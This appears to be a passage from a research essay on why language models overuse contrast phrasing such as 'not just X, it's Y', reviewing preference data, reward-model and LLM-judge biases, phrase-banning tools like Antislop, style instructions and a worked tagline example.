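If two answers are equally long and only one contains "rather than", a ratio of 1.37 means that this answer wins about 58% of the time. The ratio of 1.24 corresponds to 55%, and GPT-4o's 1.09 to 52%, which is close to the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment with overused words. The "not just" family, the closest to a slogan, is the only one with an advantage in all four datasets, with win rates between 53% and 59%. These small preferences could matter a great deal because preference optimization can turn them into large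 changes in how often a phrase appears.

However, the ratios don't match which phrases spread. The human raters favored "instead of" about as much as "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer in research papers while "rather than" spread. "Not only X but Y" spread only modestly. GPT-4o's choices fit somewhat better because they favor "rather than" over "instead of", but they also disfavor "X, not Y", which spread even faster. If commercial developers' raters have similar tastes, something else must have determined which contrasts spread.

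The evidence for the Mandarin construction is weaker. Peng and colleagues found it in a 14.7% larger share of preferred than of rejected answers in the Tülu 3 data, and in a 26.5% larger share in OLMo 2's. These differences amount to at most a few dozen answers, and neither is statistically significant after adjustment. A single answer accounts for 41 of the 145 uses in Tülu 3's preferred answers.

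### Jargon and vagueness

People can favor a feature in ordinary preference data but dislike it when it is isolated, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found with jargon in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train a group of reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time.

In the controlled test, GPT-4o added jargon to an answer and then rewrote the result in plain words. Both versions in each pair had been rewritten, which avoids the weakness in the Mandarin test. Three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Four reward models trained on the original data scored it higher 47.5% of the time.

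In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms is probably more likely to come from a capable model that got the facts right. Raters may then have rewarded the facts while the reward models learned to reward the terms. The HelpSteer ratio of 1.37 for "rather than" could arise the same way, because an answer that weighs alternatives carefully is more likely to contain the phrase. Nobody has run a controlled human test of whether raters like the phrase itself.

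Vagueness is closer to the problem with product copy. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared answers that made a few specific claims with answers that covered many aspects in general terms. In one pair, on how researchers have studied clarification questions, the specific answer discussed particular kinds of language models, while the vague one had headings such as "Diverse Applications" and "Prospective Trajectories". People preferred the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher.

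The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time. For both vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. LLM judges also favored vague answers more than people did. If a company's reward model shares this bias, it could favor "a new era of working together" over a line that names Outlook and Google Calendar. However, the human judges for vagueness were three of the researchers, and they compared answers to technical questions. Vagueness is plainly a defect in those answers but more acceptable in a headline.

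A retraining experiment suggests that the data cause these preferences. The researchers added 1,500 examples in which a jargon-filled, padded or vague answer lost, and fine-tuned the reward models on them. The models then chose vague answers 38.5% of the time and jargon-filled ones just over 23%. Their average score on a general reward-model test fell by only about 0.9%.

Reward scores also vary with how closely an answer resembles a particular language model's style. Fein and colleagues estimated this resemblance by measuring how much more predictable an answer was to one language model than to others. Its absolute correlation with the reward averaged about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. A contrast might therefore raise a score by making an answer sound like a model whose answers often win. Even comparing two answers that differ only in the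 contrast can't rule this out, because adding the contrast also changes the resemblance.

### What LLM judges miss

Developers who replace human raters with LLM judges need judges that can detect empty prose. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested this with news articles and short answers to search queries. Three professional copy editors judged whether each text was "slop", a common term for low-quality AI writing, and highlighted the problems. Irrelevant material, low information density and an unsuitable tone were among the strongest predictors of the label.

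The editors called about a third of the texts slop. Using the same guide, GPT-5 flagged 8%, o3-mini 7% and DeepSeek-V3 3%, and their agreement with the editors was close to chance. When asked to find the faulty passages, GPT-5 marked only 11% of the text the editors had highlighted, and giving it up to five worked examples barely helped.

The models' low agreement with the editors is only weak evidence against the models, because the editors also agreed with each other at close to chance level on whether a text was slop overall. The editors agreed much more on which passages had problems. The stronger evidence is that the models flagged few texts and missed most of those passages. A model that seldom notices padding or an unsuitable tone is a poor safeguard against promotional copy. However, these three models are now old, and the study didn't specifically examine contrasts.

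One theory is that as a model learns to write in this style, it also comes to prefer the style when judging. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested a version of this with two families of small open models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. At each training stage, a model wrote short stories and also chose between pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the models' stories easier to predict, by 7% to 9% per token for OLMo 2 and about 24% for Zephyr. But when the trained models were asked which story was better, the best estimates showed no model's preference for the more predictable one rising by even one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data can't exclude a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

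An LLM judge's preference for contrasts therefore doesn't necessarily come from its own writing habits, although predictability is a much broader feature than one construction. The same experiment exposed a problem with using a small model to choose a tagline. Assistant training made the judges more sensitive to story length and display order. When asked which story was "more creative", one trained judge chose a version with its words scrambled over the actual story 87% of the time.

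### Instructions to be honest

Contrasts might also come from what developers tell models and raters to value. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* suggests that training for honesty could encourage them, because naming a stronger claim and then declining to make it is an easy way to look careful. An example from a paper is "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

Part of this can be tested with UltraFeedback, a dataset of 256,000 model-written answers. For each answer, the model received a randomly chosen instruction to be helpful, honest or truthful, to state its confidence, or to avoid harm, so differences between the groups are effects of the instruction. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15%, of "instead of" by 13% and of "not X but Y" by 34%. It lowered the odds of "not only X but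 Y" and its variants with "just" or "merely" by 32%.

An honesty instruction therefore seems an unlikely source of "This isn't just a calendar. It's a new era of working together", because it made the closest pattern in the test less common. It could have contributed to the milder corrective phrasing now typical of OpenAI's models. But not every request for caution encourages such phrasing, since the instruction to state a confidence level lowered the odds of "rather than" by 15%. The answers also came from 2023 models, and an instruction in a prompt isn't the same as a reward during training.

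Reward models may also favor cautious wording that still sounds confident. All five that Fein and colleagues tested scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A contrast lets a writer qualify a claim without sounding unsure, so training might favor it as a compromise, though nobody has tested this.

### The missing test on taglines

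None of these experiments used a headline, a product description or an error message. The closest is *Creativity Benchmark*, in which Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy make 11,012 comparisons of campaign ideas for 100 brands. The ideas came from 16 models and were each under 50 words long. Opinions were divided enough that the highest-rated model would beat the lowest-rated one only about 61% of the time. Three LLM judge setups agreed only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' rankings. Developers who use such judges to improve marketing copy may therefore be training for something the professionals don't value, but the benchmark compared whole ideas, not phrasing.

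*LLM-Generated Ads* has the same limitation. Clicks split almost evenly between AI-written and human-written advertisements, but that total combines two opposite results. Of the two advertisements aimed at anxious readers, the AI-written one got 24.9% of all clicks and the human-written one got 17.0%. Of the two aimed at readers open to new experiences, the human-written one got about 31.8% and the AI-written one about 26.2%. Totals like these could hide a preference for one phrase.

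Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost by writing the four versions of each tagline and having people choose between them without knowing the purpose of the study. If people chose the line with the contrast 57% of the time, about 400 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Error messages would need a different measure, such as whether readers knew what to do next.

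Outsiders could also score the taglines with open reward models, but those are a doubtful guide to the private ones. The open models tested here are mostly small, and their scores conflict even on which half of a contrast should come first. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could score the same taglines with the reward models they use in training.

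## What happens when developers and users try to remove the phrases

Trying to remove a phrase is another way to test why models use it. A company that had planted contrast constructions as a watermark would try to stop users from removing them. If the constructions are only a habit of wording, a ban should eliminate them. If they serve a purpose that training rewards, such as making a product sound important, a model that can't use one form should switch to another with the same effect.

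These results would only partly distinguish between the two explanations. A ban could suppress a phrase that came from advertising as easily as one that raters had rewarded. A switch to another form would also fit both explanations, because advertisers have many ways to make a calendar sound important and a model could have learned all of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI has worked on its models' best-known habits one at a time. It removed the reward behind their habit of mentioning goblins, and according to TBPN Digest's *Has AI ruined the em dash* (2025), its chief executive announced that ChatGPT would finally obey users who ruled out em dashes in their custom instructions, which are preferences saved for all conversations. The default style changed too, and Druck found that GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5. But replacing the em dash in "This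 isn't just a calendar—it's a new era" with a period leaves the promotional claim unchanged.

In July 2026, Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behavior at OpenAI, acknowledged to Oremus, for an article in The Atlantic, that ChatGPT uses "contrastive phrasing" too often and that this can feel formulaic. Romaniuk said OpenAI was working on ways to vary the chatbot's phrasing and suggested that users try custom instructions in the meantime. Astra still had its twelvefold excess of corrective phrasing that September, though its training may have begun before the work Romaniuk described.

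OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI suggests revisiting prompts that say "be concise". Shorter answers have room for fewer contrasts, but the number per 1,000 words could stay the same.

In its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because such words "come off as disingenuous". Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude website and mobile app, and Willison (2026) compared this one with the version for Fable 5 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*.

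Druck found that Claude Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as the later Opus 5.5 did. But Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5, and the total number of tells of AI writing fell by only 4%.

Opus 5.5 still used some contrasting phrases far more often than human writers did. It used "rather than simply" at 32 times the human rate, "not only about" at 13 times, and the pattern "is more than a … it", with up to three words in the gap, at 98 times. "This is more than a calendar. It's a new era" fits that pattern and makes the same contrast as "not just a calendar", but a search for "not just" would miss it. These figures compare Opus 5.5 with human writers, so they don't show that the pattern replaced an older one.

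### How Antislop blocks a phrase

People outside the companies have built stronger tools. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes software that finds a model's overused phrases, blocks them as the model writes, and then trains the model to avoid them.

To find the phrases, researchers had each model write 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. They divided the frequency of each word, pair of words and group of three words in the models' responses by its frequency in human text. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. The researchers dropped very common words before counting pairs and groups of three, so those counts would probably miss a phrase like "not just". They counted "It's not X, it's Y" separately and found that some models used it up to 6.3 times as often as human writers did.

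The blocking program works as follows.

1. The model writes normally while the program records each token and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. The program checks the text for banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
3. When it finds one, it goes back to the first token of the match and divides that token's probability by 10^(10s), where s is a strength from 0 to 1.
4. The model draws again, but only from tokens that are reasonably likely compared with the most likely one.
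5. If it draws the same token again, the program lets the phrase through.

The last two steps keep a ban from producing nonsense. Suppose a user wants an essay about tapestry weaving and "tapestry" is on the banned list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next option, "mural", 0.05%. At a strength of 0.2, the program divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, which leaves 0.99%, and "mural" is only about 5% as likely. If the program discards options less than 10% as likely as the top one, it removes "mural" and keeps "tapestry". At a strength of 1, the program divides by ten billion, which makes "tapestry" effectively impossible.

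A cruder method bans the first token of a phrase everywhere. If a model splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also bans "cat". The method would be especially bad for interface text, because banning a phrase that starts with "not" would rule out "Your file was not saved."

The blocking program also produces training data. Each time it goes back, it saves the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, "Elara" is rejected and "Nadia" and "Freya" are acceptable. Training raises each alternative's score until it leads the rejected token by a margin m. If the current lead is Δ, the example's weight is

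(m − Δ)/m, limited to values between 0 and 1

With a margin of 2, an alternative that leads by 1 point gets half weight, and one that leads by 2 gets none, so training stops increasing its lead. A further penalty keeps the scores of unrelated tokens close to their original values.

Paech and colleagues tested the methods on Gemma with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100, and the original model got 67.8.

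| Method | Banned phrases removed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking during writing | 100% | Slightly above the original |
| Single-token training | 83% to 92% | 67.3 to 68.9 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 81% to 82% | 54.6 to 63.0 |

Banning first tokens was the most damaging method, with a score of 28 on the longest list. Blocking phrases during writing cut the model's speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000, although a company checking its product copy would need a much shorter list. Single-token training avoids this slowdown but didn't work equally well on every model. It removed only 66% of the phrases from Llama 3.3 70B, which received a more limited version because this kind of training tended to make it repeat itself.

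The writing scores are weak evidence that readers would like the results. GPT-5 missed most of the faulty passages that professional editors marked in Shaib and colleagues' study, and the scored texts were fiction rather than product copy.

In a separate test, banning the "not X, but Y" family of phrases reduced their rate to zero in Qwen3 4B, another small open model. This was nearly guaranteed, because the researchers counted the same patterns that the program blocked. They didn't count "rather than" or "more than a", so the model could have kept making contrasts in those forms.

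### One-line instructions and retrained models

Boggia tried several cheaper methods in Italian. In the first test, three Claude models of different sizes wrote speeches, argumentative essays and promotional texts, with and without an extra line in the prompt telling them to write affirmatively and naming the constructions to avoid. With the line, the rate of contrast constructions fell by 72% in speeches and 70% in essays. It fell by 48% in promotional copy, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.43), since each condition had only 12 texts. Contrast constructions disappeared from the two larger models' writing and fell by about half in the smallest model's.

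In other tests, a program chose whichever of six drafts had the fewest contrasts, or a model rewrote its own draft. Boggia also used 797 plain answers to train an adapter for Qwen2.5 7B. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user can attach to a model and turn up or down. The table gives contrasts per 10,000 words before and after each change.

| Method | Promotional copy | Argumentative essays |
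|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 32.3 → 16.8 | 56.9 → 17.2 |
| Best of six drafts | 82.1 → 33.6 | 75.0 → 29.1 |
| Rewriting the draft | 82.1 → 0 | 75.0 → 0 |
| Adapter at a quarter of full strength | 68.5 → 96.0 | 51.3 → 38.2 |
| Adapter at half strength | 68.5 → 32.7 | 51.3 → 37.5 |
| Adapter at full strength | 68.5 → 14.1 | 51.3 → 0 |

The starting rate for promotional copy varies from 32.3 to 82.1 between runs, so the exact reductions mean little. The rise at a quarter of the adapter's full strength may be noise or a real side effect of partial retraining. Either way, a developer who used the adapter at low strength could end up with more slogans.

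Boggia's earlier adapter, trained with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers, learned to tell which answer in a pair was preferred, but the contrast rate in its own writing rose from 60.3 to 68.9. Paech and colleagues also had trouble removing phrases with DPO, though in their case it damaged the writing. Showing the model plain answers to imitate worked much better in Boggia's experiment. That doesn't mean the habit originally came from imitation, because training can remove a habit without reversing what caused it.

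People use the construction too, so removing it completely also makes text sound unnatural. Interface text sometimes needs a contrast, as in "This removes the photo from the album, not from your phone." Boggia recommends matching the human rate for each genre, but checked only informally whether the adapter's texts were still coherent and on task.

### Whether the contrast returns in another form

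The closest evidence of substitution comes from machine-written research papers. In the paper-writing test from *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, GPT-4o reviewed each paper, and the model that had written it then revised it. The table shows uses per 1,000 words before and after revision, for papers based on abstracts from 2026.

| Model | "Rather than" | "X, not Y" |
|---|---|---|
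| GPT-6 Sol | 2.24 → 1.89 | 1.42 → 1.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.80 → 2.20 | 0.31 → 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.06 → 1.02 | 0.20 → 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.03 → 1.20 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

GPT-6 Sol's results are only suggestive evidence that one contrast replaced another. "Rather than" declined, "X, not Y" grew, and their combined rate rose slightly, from 3.66 to 3.83. But nobody had banned "rather than" or mentioned it in the prompts. When a model removed the phrase from a sentence, it usually didn't put another contrast in its place, and the new contrasts mostly appeared elsewhere.

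The purpose of the contrasts also changed in revision. Two language models classified samples of "rather than" by purpose, including disavowal, in which writers decline a stronger claim or reject a dismissive description of their work. Disavowals rose from 6% of the sampled uses in first drafts to 26% in revisions in GPT-6 Sol's papers, and from 11% to 23% in Claude's. The models may have been responding to reviewers who thought the papers' claims were too strong, though the researchers didn't test this. If so, the models used the contrasts because they needed to qualify their claims, and banning one phrase wouldn't remove that need.

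Product copy differs from other writing because headline writers usually want a bigger claim. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether a model writing product copy replaces a banned phrase with similar ones. A test could have a model write several hundred product descriptions with and without a ban on "not just", then compare how often "more than a", "rather than" and superlatives appear.

### Instructions for websites and apps

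Design tools rely mainly on instructions. Claude Design, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, builds websites and other designs from a written request. Valiukas captured its system prompt from a browser session and made it public in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*. The prompt forbids filler content and tells the model to ask at least ten questions before it starts and to check with the user before adding sections or copy.

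Valiukas credits these rules for much of the tool's quality, but bases that judgment on one session, with no comparison to a session without the rules. The prompt's list of AI clichés is about gradients, fonts and boxes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* has a similar instruction against the "AI slop" look, which covers typography, color, motion and backgrounds. A website could follow all of this visual advice and still have the headline "This isn't just a calendar."

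Anthropic has an instruction aimed at wording. DAIR.AI Academy's tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* quotes the instruction's definition of "mannered prose" as prose that uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. The tutorial applies this definition to a budgeting app's message, "Automatic imports give your budget a clearer runway". The edited version says that automatic imports can save time.

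Style instructions can contain the habits they forbid. Anthropic's definition of mannered prose lists "this point earns its keep" as an example, but the Claude Design prompt says that every element should "earn its place". The definition also uses a contrast construction when it says that mannered phrases exist "to display the writer, not to convey the idea". This could matter because Anthropic advises developers that a prompt's style may influence the style of the answer.

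The same guide recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what to avoid. For an error message, that could be "Say what happened and what the reader can do next." Paech and colleagues similarly warn that naming forbidden words in a prompt can backfire. Boggia's successful instruction included both what to do and what to avoid, so the result doesn't show which part worked.

Users' reports are even less reliable. Oremus describes a Reddit user who recommended pasting Claude's text into a second chatbot and telling it to act as a copy editor with a strict ban on "negative pairings". In atomic14's *My eyes! The output style does nothing!*, a programmer describes making Claude write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English. Claude's messages seemed shorter and clearer at first, with fewer odd analogies. Later they seemed as empty as before, and the programmer suspected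 that the improvement had been mostly relief at a change. The programmer later blamed the project's older documents, which were full of the previous style and may have led Claude to imitate it. This anecdote is about messages during coding and includes no count of any phrase.

### Reworking one tagline

An invented tagline shows why a lower count of contrasts may not improve product copy.

| Change | Result |
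|---|---|
| Original | This isn't just a calendar. It's a new era of working together. |
| Ban "not just" | This is more than a calendar. It's a new era of working together. |
| Delete the contrast | It's a new era of working together. |
| Ban grand claims as well | It's a better way to work together. |
| Start from the facts | A shared calendar for teams of up to 50 people. It syncs with Outlook and Google Calendar. |

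The third version would pass every contrast count described here, but it is worse than the original because the edit deleted the half containing "calendar", the only word that identified the product. The fourth version is more modest but just as uninformative.

Only the last version helps a customer decide, and it contains facts that couldn't come from editing the original. If a user types only "headline for a calendar app", the model doesn't know the size limit or which services the app works with. If slogans are banned, it can write something vague or invent a feature. Claude Design's instruction to ask questions first addresses this more directly than a list of forbidden phrases. Error messages have the same problem, because a model can't write "Your file didn't save because your storage is full" unless the developer tells it what went wrong.
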